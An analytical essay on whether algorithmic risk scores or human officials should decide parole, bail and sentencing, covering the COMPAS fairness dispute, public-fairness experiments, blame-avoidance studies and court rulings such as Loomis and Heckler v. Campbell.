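The prospect of parole can change the behaviour that parole boards try to predict. In *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013), the economist Ilyana Kuziemko studied a policy change in Georgia in the late 1990s, when the parole board began requiring prisoners convicted of certain offences to serve at least 90% of their sentences. These prisoners broke prison rules more often, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and were more likely to return to prison after their release than prisoners whom the change did not affect. They seem to have put less effort into changing once it could no longer get them out early.

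Kuziemko also found signs that Georgia's parole board could judge risk. In 1981 overcrowding led the state to release hundreds of prisoners at once, and those the board had planned to hold longer went back to prison more often. But the board used guidelines that included a risk score, so the result is not evidence that clinical judgment alone can predict risk.

Prisoners would lose most of this incentive if parole depended on a score like Burgess's, which was built almost entirely on facts they could not change. But Kuziemko compared discretionary parole with nearly fixed sentences, not with a formula. A formula that gave points for finishing a programme would also give prisoners a reason to finish it, and they would know in advance how much it counted. Some would enrol only for the points. A board that meets the prisoner might notice that, although the Pennsylvania interviews give little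 reason to expect it.

### Judging individuals by what others did

Even if group statistics are accurate, as Grove and Meehl insisted, a prisoner may feel entitled to a decision that considers him and not only the people who resemble him on paper.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer replied in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all judgment generalizes. For example, a parole board member may trust a prisoner because he has a job waiting and a family that visits. The board member is assuming that such prisoners usually do well, whether or not anyone has checked. If Schauer is right, officials can choose between tested and untested generalizations but cannot avoid generalizing.

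Evidence from Texas suggests that judges do generalize, and that they do it differently from one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County. It set aside the decisions that no simple model of a magistrate could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. For 17 of the 21, a few yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions. However, the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so a rule of always refusing would have done nearly as well overall. The same magistrate treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or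 younger.

Some departures from these simple rules had a reason. When the researchers read the records of a sample of unexplained decisions, every one involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county or a detail of the case missing from the database. So the magistrates did sometimes respond to the individual, but apparently in a minority of cases.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) accepts group evidence for predictions but is more cautious about using it to establish what someone did. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been red. The owner, who is out and knows only how often the screen is blue, would believe it was blue either way. If courts convicted people on evidence like the owner's,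 obeying the law would not protect anyone from punishment, and people would have less reason to obey it. Bail and parole forecasts don't establish guilt, so Huq sees no obvious objection to basing them on group data, as states do when they require seat belts.

That comparison is incomplete because a seat belt law imposes the same small burden on everyone, while a parole forecast can keep one person in prison and let another go. And if the forecast uses only facts a prisoner cannot change, he cannot protect himself by behaving well. Huq identifies a very similar problem with convictions based on statistics.

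Huq also considers whether people should have a general right to a human decision, which European data protection law has partly adopted. He examines the main arguments for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part, the need for reasons and the growing power of the state, and concludes that none of them justifies it. One of his cases is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing help because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. An employee who looked into the result found the mistake. Huq replies that people make mistakes too, and that adding a human reviewer to every case could well produce more errors overall. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives his example of exam grades, where human reviewers may replace correct grades with wrong ones if the appeals come mainly from wealthy parents whose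 children deserved their low marks.

He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead. He means that the tool should not rely on flawed data, should meet the usual industry standards and should respect constitutional concerns such as privacy and equality, which differs from calibration in the statistical sense. The remedy for someone like Taylor would be a better system rather than a person to appeal to.

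This is a good argument for letting tested tools make predictions, but it does not address large parts of sentencing. Huq himself says that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical component, and that many court decisions have one. He adds that a machine's goals must be fully specified before anyone can use it, whereas human discretion lets the law's aims stay open and develop over time.

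### Being judged by someone who could stand in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judges on grounds that would still apply if machines became much more accurate. They expect the common defence, that humans catch errors machines miss, to weaken as technology improves. They argue instead that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be open to having such decisions made about them. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be on trial herself, which gives her reason to take the decision seriously and makes the verdict an act of self-government rather than something imposed from outside. Because a machine can't go to prison, they conclude that courts will not be ready for robot judges until they also have robot defendants.

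In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that mercy is essential to a humane legal system, that it depends on being able to imagine oneself in the other person's position, and that no machine could provide it even in principle.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal matters only because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If the aim is to prevent callous sentences, for instance, a legislature could limit the severity of a machine's sentences. The role-reversal argument also fits juries, its main example, better than parole, because jurors come from the general public, while few parole board members expect to apply for parole themselves.

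Parole boards in Alabama and West Virginia have mostly used their discretion to be harsher than their guidelines, rather than more merciful.

Chakravarti, a scholar of juries writing in May 2026, stresses doubt rather than mercy. She argues that jurors must decide what kind of doubt they have and bear the moral weight of possibly punishing an innocent person. In her view, an AI system can measure its uncertainty but cannot do either of these things. Her argument concerns guilt, where someone must answer for a verdict about the past, and it applies less clearly to a forecast of whether a defendant will miss a court date.

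### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that mistakes in COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones. Among defendants who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of the white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28% of the Black ones.

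Northpointe, as the owner of COMPAS was then called, replied that a score meant about the same thing for both groups. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had their figures right but used different definitions of fairness, and a tool generally cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Suppose a tool rates people in two groups of 100 as being at high or low risk of reoffending. In each group, 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low risk, so a rating means the same thing in both groups. However, 50 people reoffend in group A and 30 in group B.

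| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Rated high and reoffend | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Rated low and reoffend | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Someone in group A who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high rating as a similar person in group B, even though the tool treats ratings the same way in both groups. Group A has more reoffenders, so accurate ratings must place more of its members in the high category, including more who would not reoffend.

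A designer could equalize the error rates instead. If the tool rated 80% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders as high risk in both groups, it would flag 50 people in group A, 40 of whom would reoffend, and 38 in group B, 24 of whom would. People rated high risk would then have an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 63% chance in group B.

The general rule follows from counting. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of people rated high who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low. The share of non-reoffenders rated high, *f*, is then:

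*f = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · (1 − m)*

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too. The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because *f* is then zero in both groups.

Someone therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and a forecast cannot determine the answer. This supports the view that a public decision is more than a prediction, but it does not show that judges are fairer than scores, because the equation applies to any forecaster, including a judge whose forecasts are equally reliable for both groups. Most judges do not record forecasts, so nobody can calculate these error rates for them.

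Judges are biased too. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated that differences in risk did not explain about two-thirds of the gap between the rates at which New York City judges released white and Black defendants. A formula is also easier to test for bias. Researchers can run the same case through it twice in seconds, once with a white defendant and once with a Black one, but they cannot reliably do this with a judge, as the economist Sendhil Mullainathan has pointed out.

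### What the public considers fair

Even if a machine's decisions were no less fair than a judge's, people might not accept them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments on how Americans view human and algorithmic decision procedures. In the first, 1,710 people each read about a man who was refused a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. Versions of the story differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

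Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. In a second experiment with 5,086 people, which used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58. If people objected to machines mainly because punishment involves moral judgment, the gap should have been much larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera. It was about 0.56 for the sentence and 0.35 for the camera, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

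In the second experiment, when the algorithm held a hearing, the gap between its ratings and those of a human who held none shrank by about 44%. When the algorithm's decision was understandable, the gap between it and a human whose reasoning was opaque shrank by about 48%. An algorithm that offered both was rated about as highly as a human who offered neither. But hearings and understandable decisions raised the ratings of human judges at least as much, so neither narrowed the gap when the human and the algorithm followed the same procedure.

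Explanations helped more in a German study. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people about decisions on moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student to university. Reasons that applied the criteria to the particular case raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two. However, these were all administrative decisions, and none could lead to imprisonment.

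Chen and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the decision-maker. Beliefs about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, its thoroughness for 27%, its understanding of Smith for 12% and whether he had a chance to speak for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, but they suggest that many people prefer human judges because they expect humans to do the job better. That preference might fade if machines proved more accurate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually call for governments to use AI in such decisions.

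These experiments compared a human with a machine acting alone, but most agencies give a score to a person who decides. Even so, 56% of American adults in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey considered automated risk scores for people up for parole unacceptable. More recently, in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the fairness gap disappeared overall, although among Black liberals it only shrank. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with 264 people, likewise found that people viewed joint decisions much as they viewed human ones.

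A legislature can therefore easily win public acceptance for its use of scores by keeping them advisory. But the gap closed even when the human barely looked at the recommendation. A judge who approves whatever the algorithm recommends can make a bad algorithm seem fair, a danger the 2026 team calls "human-washing".

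## The view that someone must take the blame

An official who has the final say also answers for the result. When a parolee commits a murder, people want to know who released him. Voters can hold a judge responsible by removing him from office, which they cannot do with a scoring table. Some scholars think blame helps explain why people still make these decisions, but two claims about blame are often confused. One is that institutions keep a person in the process to take the blame for the system's mistakes. The other is that officials welcome a score because they can point to it when a decision goes wrong. The evidence for the two claims differs.

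### The person who shields the system

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave the claim about institutions its best-known name. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's main examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". She points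 out that other people had at least as much control, including the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored problems with the pipes for weeks.

A parole board member differs from those operators because she can refuse parole to anyone and usually has time to read the file. If she releases a man with a high risk score and he reoffends, it is fair to ask her why. Elish's idea fits better where a reviewer has formal power to override but lacks the time or information to use it. Elish also says people can become crumple zones by accident, so her cases show that operators take the blame, but not that anyone kept them in the job for that purpose.

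Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, comes closer to describing a motive. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed tools look acceptable, since an agency or vendor can answer any complaint by pointing to the person who checks the results. When researchers found racial bias in one company's health care algorithm, the company similarly replied that the output was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients. Green adds, in an interview reported by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, that the overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

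### Who took the blame in Australia and the Netherlands

Two welfare scandals offer a test, because in both of them official inquiries eventually asked who was responsible.

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded about A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from more than 400,000 people under a scheme known as Robodebt. A computer took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income in the second half, the computer would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. She would seem to have hidden A$13,000 and would have to prove that she hadn't.

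Robodebt, though not a predictive system, shows what can happen when an agency removes people from a process. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records, and the scheme saved money largely by dropping that work. Some front-line employees warned their managers that the debts were wrong. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In 2023 a royal commission blamed ministers and senior officials, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who rejected its findings about him. The following year the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct.

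The Dutch tax authority did keep people in the process. For years it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and a small error on a form often meant they had to repay everything they had received. From 2013 a statistical model gave applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the system did not show them why a score was high. Without that information, a reviewer can check the paperwork but cannot judge whether the suspicion makes sense. The model was only part of the problem. In one notorious investigation, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used.

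In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry criticized the tax authority, ministers, parliament itself and the courts that had upheld the repayments. The cabinet resigned the next month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election.

Neither inquiry mainly targeted junior staff. The benefit recipients had been blamed for years, and the blame then moved to people at the top. The Dutch reviewers did not end up absorbing it, even though they had handled the files. These cases are a weak test, however, because both systems wronged thousands of people in the same way, which nobody could plausibly blame on one careless clerk. It is easier to blame one person after a single murder by a man on bail, because there is only one decision to examine and one name on the order.

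### The recommendation that shields the judge

The best evidence that officials want protection from blame comes from Kentucky's 2011 bail law, which recommended release without money bail for defendants with fewer than 14 points. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer on the phone a reason as short as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025) examines how judges responded, using about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013.

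Albright compared defendants who scored just below each cutoff on the form with those who scored just above it. The table shows how much more often the lower-scoring group got lenient bail, meaning release without having to post money.

| Line on the form | What changes at the line | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between 5 and 6 points | The label, from low to moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
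| Between 13 and 14 points | The label, from moderate to high, and after the law the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The gap between 13 and 14 points grew by 6.2 percentage points once the recommendation applied. Part of that growth could have another cause, because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk label, which some judges may have ignored before. Albright used the lower line to estimate how many, since the recommendation is the same on both sides of it. The gap there was already 80% as large before the law as afterwards, so judges had probably been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concluded that the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges gave lenient bail to only 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this amounts to a rise of 30–40% for defendants near the line. (The 50% rise that McKay reported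 for these defendants came from an earlier version of the paper.)

The recommendation told judges nothing new about a defendant who had already been labelled moderate. Albright's explanation is that it made mistakes cheaper. In her model, a judge who requires money bail risks some criticism for jailing someone, while a judge who doesn't risks much more if the defendant commits a crime. The judge requires money bail when:

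*chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake*

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the judge counts a visible mistake as a loss of 10. The expected loss from leniency is 2. If money bail would lead to detention half the time and the judge counts detaining someone as a loss of 3, the expected loss from money bail is 1.5, so he requires it. Now suppose the legislature recommends leniency, and the judge can say that he followed its advice. If that reduces the loss from a mistake to 6, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.2, and he releases the defendant even though the defendant's risk has not changed.

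Albright tested whether recommendations influence judges only by informing them, using people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. Any judge could see without a form that these people were low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%. New information does not easily explain that rise.

But Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have become more lenient because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because following a recommendation was easier than giving a reason to depart from it. Her results fit those explanations about as well. They also suggest that if anything protected judges from blame, it was the legislature's advice on how to use the score, since the score itself had been available before the law.

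The law's protection from blame also had limits. Among all low- and moderate-risk defendants, lenient decisions rose from 31% to about 46%, so judges still required money or detention in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no effect on incarceration rates. Lenient decisions can become more common without lowering incarceration, because defendants who would have paid bail are released either way.

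### Judges who face an election

If judges follow an algorithm's recommendations in order to avoid blame, they should follow them more closely when blame would harm them most. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested this on bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention for 20% of defendants, and judges released about two-thirds of those.

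Just before an election, the judges who were running became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, and shortly afterwards they went back to normal. This timing is hard to explain by a change of mind about the algorithm's accuracy, because a judge who had come to trust it in October would presumably still trust it in January. Pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) changed little, but with 17 judges and one election, the study could easily have missed a small fall.

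A recommendation made judges in Kentucky more lenient, whereas here an election made judges follow the harsh recommendations. Both results are consistent with judges worrying about releasing the wrong person. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described the same worry about ignoring a warning that a student was at high risk.

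Judges have described this worry themselves. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan 2024) reports how 27 judges in four large urban courts described their use of risk scores. One said that a judge's worst nightmare is to release someone on a low bond who then hurts somebody. Judges in one county spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that would put them in the paper the next day. Another judge admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up.

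The judges did not consistently defer to the scores. Most hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions, but when a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite" the score and then give their own view of the case. One detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not count. That may have been sensible, and we cannot tell from the interviews whether judges had good reasons or were protecting themselves. But Esthappan found that judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than a score, whereas being more lenient could lose them an election.

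Unlike general distrust of algorithms, fear of blame can explain why parole boards in Alabama and West Virginia and the override rules in Allegheny County lean towards caution. In both settings, the public is less likely to notice the mistake that is easier to make.

### Whether the public accepts the excuse

A judge who uses a risk score to avoid blame is assuming that other people will accept it as an excuse. Legal scholars have made the same assumption. They worry that cautious judges will stop thinking for themselves, because a judge who releases a high-scoring defendant will look reckless if the defendant reoffends, while a judge who follows an inaccurate score can blame the algorithm.

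In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested these worries in two preregistered experiments on three representative American samples. They asked people how much they blamed a judge who had been advised by an algorithm. The results did not support the expected pattern of blame, whether or not the judge had agreed with the algorithm.

Following the risk score may therefore protect judges from blame less than they think. The hope of protection could still influence them, because a judge acts on the blame she expects. The experiments may also have measured the wrong audience. A survey respondent reads about a fictional case and has no stake in it, whereas an elected judge has to worry that an opponent will put the worst case of her career in an advertisement. The opponent could easily accuse her of ignoring the risk score, even if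 most voters would not have thought of that themselves.

### Discretion or a signature

Esthappan's interviews suggest that an advisory score is more useful to a judge than either a binding score or none, because she can cite it when it helps and set it aside when it doesn't. This might be why officials who want to avoid blame don't prefer a binding score, even though nobody could then hold them responsible for the outcome. Officials therefore have selfish reasons both to defend their discretion and to welcome scores, and the common arrangement, an advisory score, lets them have both.

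Legislators have a reason to leave risk scores non-binding. If they made a score binding, they would be partly responsible whenever someone paroled because of it went on to kill. A score that can only keep people in prison carries much less of this risk, and that is the kind Louisiana's legislature made binding on its parole board. But blame does not explain everything legislators do. Hawaii's law requires its board to release low-risk prisoners unless an exception applies, and Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency for 90% of defendants.

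An institution can have someone to blame without that person deciding anything, as long as their name is on the order and the rules allowed them to refuse. A reviewer who approves 200 recommendations a day meets that requirement as well as a judge who reads every file, and costs less. The need for someone to blame is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a human signature than to keep human judgment. It gives some reason to keep real discretion, but only because a reviewer who merely signs may not keep taking the blame for long. If an inquiry finds that the reviewer had no time to read the file, or never learned why the computer had flagged it, the blame is likely to pass to whoever designed the job.

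A more respectable version of the argument is that people in a democracy should be able to find out who made a decision, hear the reasons and vote that person out. This requires someone with real power to decide differently, but not necessarily the official who handles the case. Legislators who set a cut-off for release also have to face the voters, and they can explain one public rule more easily than a board can explain thousands of separate decisions.

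## Does the law require a human decision?

If the law forbids officials to let a score decide, it hardly matters whether they distrust algorithms or fear blame. Courts and legislatures have adopted three different rules, and not all of them keep a person in charge:

- A human-decision rule requires a person to make the decision.
- A sole-reliance rule lets officials use a score but forbids them to decide on the score alone.
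- A right to contest lets the person affected challenge the score, or show that it does not fit their case.

A law can require a human to make the decision, forbid relying solely on a score, or give people a right to contest the decision. Only the right to contest is compatible with a binding score. Suppose a parole board releases every prisoner with a low score and nobody else. If its members vote on each prisoner, a human makes the decision, at least on paper, but the board still relies solely on the score. If a computer issues the releases and prisoners can appeal against mistakes in their scores, the state respects only the right to contest. A judge who weighs a secret score along with the rest of the file meets the first two requirements, but leaves the defendant very little to contest.

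### Individual treatment in death penalty cases

American law comes closest to guaranteeing a human decision in death penalty cases. In 1974 North Carolina made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had been a lookout in a robbery in which another man shot a shop cashier. According to the prosecution's evidence, the gunman had hit Woodson and threatened to kill him to make him come along, but the court could not consider such facts when sentencing him. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). One objection in the lead opinion was that the law treated convicted people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

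Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that let a judge weigh only a short list of reasons for mercy. Sandra Lockett had driven the getaway car in a fatal robbery, and her minor role was not on the list. The Court ruled that whoever decides whether to impose a death sentence must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or crime that might justify a lesser sentence. A binding score could not meet that requirement, so these cases in effect require a human to decide.

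The rule doesn't extend far beyond the death penalty. The lead opinion in Woodson's case said that individual treatment in other sentences was generally "enlightened policy rather than a constitutional imperative". In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court let a state impose automatic life without parole for possessing a large amount of cocaine, although it later made an exception for offenders under 18. If a legislature can fix a prison term without anyone considering the offender as an individual, it is hard to see why a right to individual treatment would forbid a score, which at least uses information about the person beyond the offence. A score could still break other constitutional rules, for example by using the defendant's sex as a factor.

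### Risk scores at sentencing

In the leading cases on risk scores, state courts have mostly adopted sole-reliance rules, which let a judge consider a score but not base a decision on it alone. An Indiana judge sentenced Anthony Malenchik to six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen property as a habitual offender. At the hearing, the judge mentioned Malenchik's high score of 41 out of 54 on the LSI-R, a risk assessment tool. An appeals court had written in an earlier case that relying on such a score to set a sentence was an abuse of discretion.

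The Indiana Supreme Court, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), disagreed and encouraged judges to consider scores. Its opinion quotes research showing that actuarial tools predict risk more accurately than officers' clinical judgment. But the court allowed scores only as a supplement to other evidence. Judges could not use them to determine the length of a sentence or count them as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance.

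One of the court's reasons was that the LSI-R's manual says it was never designed to help set a just penalty. Another was that many of its items depend on a probation officer's ratings, which the judge might not share. That is a good reason to let the judge correct a rating, but a weaker reason to let the judge combine the ratings too, because formulas combine facts better than people do.

The limits also leave scores with considerable influence. A judge may not use a score to choose between a three-year and a six-year sentence, but may use it in deciding whether to suspend the whole sentence, which can determine whether the defendant goes to prison or home. The ban on treating scores as mitigating can also hurt low-risk defendants. *J.S. v. State* (2010), a summary by the Indiana Office of Court Services, describes a companion case in which a man complained that the trial judge had not counted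 his relatively low score in his favour. The court responded by citing the rule it had just set in Malenchik's case.

Wisconsin's highest court went into more detail six years later. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis argued that using COMPAS denied him due process because its method was secret, it judged him by group data and it took his sex into account.

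The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record in the COMPAS report, even if he couldn't see how the tool weighed them. A defendant can therefore show that he has 11 earlier arrests rather than 12, but he can't contest the formula or tell whether the correction should change his score. A 2019 Idaho statute, by contrast, lets defendants see all the calculations behind their own pretrial scores, and a tool's maker cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret.

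The court also accepted that men reoffend more than women and that a tool that ignored sex would be less accurate for both. As for group data, it thought a score could help a judge reach an individualized decision, provided the score was not the determining factor. It required every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the tool's owner has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
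- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
- its designers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

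The court expected the list to change as new evidence came in. The warnings are accurate, but they cover only the tool's weaknesses, not how well judges predict without it. The warning about groups applies equally to the judge's own forecasts. The court had acknowledged the problem with unaided judgment earlier in the opinion, where it called concern about ad hoc decisions "justified" and remarked that officials often decide on intuition.

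The limits that State v. Loomis places on risk scores are hard to reconcile. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Yet a judge may use it as one factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, and for some of them the score will determine whether they go. The limits might make sense if a score could support leniency but not harshness, but the trial judge cited Loomis's score as a reason to refuse him probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this because the judge had explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

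Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence, which is easy in the cases where a score is most likely to matter. Suppose a defendant's record could justify either probation or two years in prison. The judge leans towards probation, sees a high score, chooses prison and cites the record. The score decided the case, but an appeals court would see only a sentence with adequate reasons. In *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report in Urban Milwaukee, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly expected a high score to make a minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal, whatever the warnings said.

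The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so these limits bind only Wisconsin. In Massachusetts, a man named Rodriguez, who had spent decades in prison for a crime he committed at 16, challenged his parole board's reliance on a tool that rated him high-risk. The board would not explain the rating or disclose whether anyone had tested the tool on people imprisoned so young. EPIC, a privacy group, filed a brief in the case asking for more disclosure. According to its *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022), the court held that it could review whether the board had considered certain facts about Rodriguez, but not how it had done so. The decision left open whether a prisoner has a constitutional right to contest a parole score.

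### Booker's jury and Campbell's table

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory because judges were deciding facts that juries should have decided, not because it preferred human judgment to a formula. A jury had found that Freddie Booker possessed at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, which supported a guideline sentence of up to about 22 years. The judge then found, on a lower standard of proof, that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the guideline minimum to 30 years.

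The Court held that this violated Booker's right to a jury trial. If guidelines are mandatory, a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum sentence, unless the defendant admits it or it is a past conviction. Justice Stevens wanted to keep the guidelines mandatory and send the extra facts to juries, but a different majority made the guidelines advisory. Judges gained discretion as a side effect, and the ruling did not depend on their ability to predict crime. The ruling also has little bearing on parole, where a board decides how much of an already lawful sentence a prisoner will serve.

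When a government agency wanted to replace expert judgment with a table, the Supreme Court allowed it. People can claim federal disability benefits only if they can do neither their old job nor any other job that exists in significant numbers. Until 1978, a vocational expert usually testified at each hearing about whether such jobs existed, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government replaced this testimony with a published grid. An official determines the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, then finds the matching rule in the grid, which shows whether suitable jobs exist. If suitable jobs exist, the official must find that the claimant is not disabled.

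Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back, lost her claim this way. The hearing officer decided that she could still do light work, then applied the grid, which classified her as not disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court approved the method in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), even though the law called for an individual decision based on a hearing. The agency still had to establish each claimant's abilities from evidence, but the number of jobs in the economy did not depend on the claimant, so the agency could determine it once. It had good reason to do so, since it handled about 2.3 million claims a year. Claimants could also argue that the grid did not describe them accurately. The case therefore concerns the right to contest a decision, and it shows how much automation is compatible with that right.

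Two justices criticized the hearing. One doctor had limited Campbell to lifting 10 pounds, and light work can involve lifting 20, but the hearing officer never asked Campbell about the limit. Justice Marshall wrote that if the officer had found her unable to do light work, the same guidelines would have entitled her to benefits. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981. If the first decision was wrong, the mistake came from the hearing officer's fact-finding rather than from the guidelines.

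A parole system could use the same design. A hearing would establish a prisoner's record, age and conduct, a table would give the reoffending rate of similar people, and a published cut-off would decide the outcome. But the comparison is imperfect, because the grid in Campbell's case described the job market, whereas a parole table would be used to predict how one person will behave. The law also protects liberty more strongly than benefits, and the Court did not consider whether the grid was constitutional because Campbell raised that argument too late.

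### Canada, Europe and Britain

Courts can also demand better evidence about a tool without ruling on who should make the final decision. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life in a Canadian prison, complained that the prison service assessed him with five psychological and actuarial tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the service had broken a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional arguments and did not order the service to stop using the tools. His case is closest to a right to contest, but it went further than Loomis's because Ewert could challenge the tools themselves as well as the facts entered into them.

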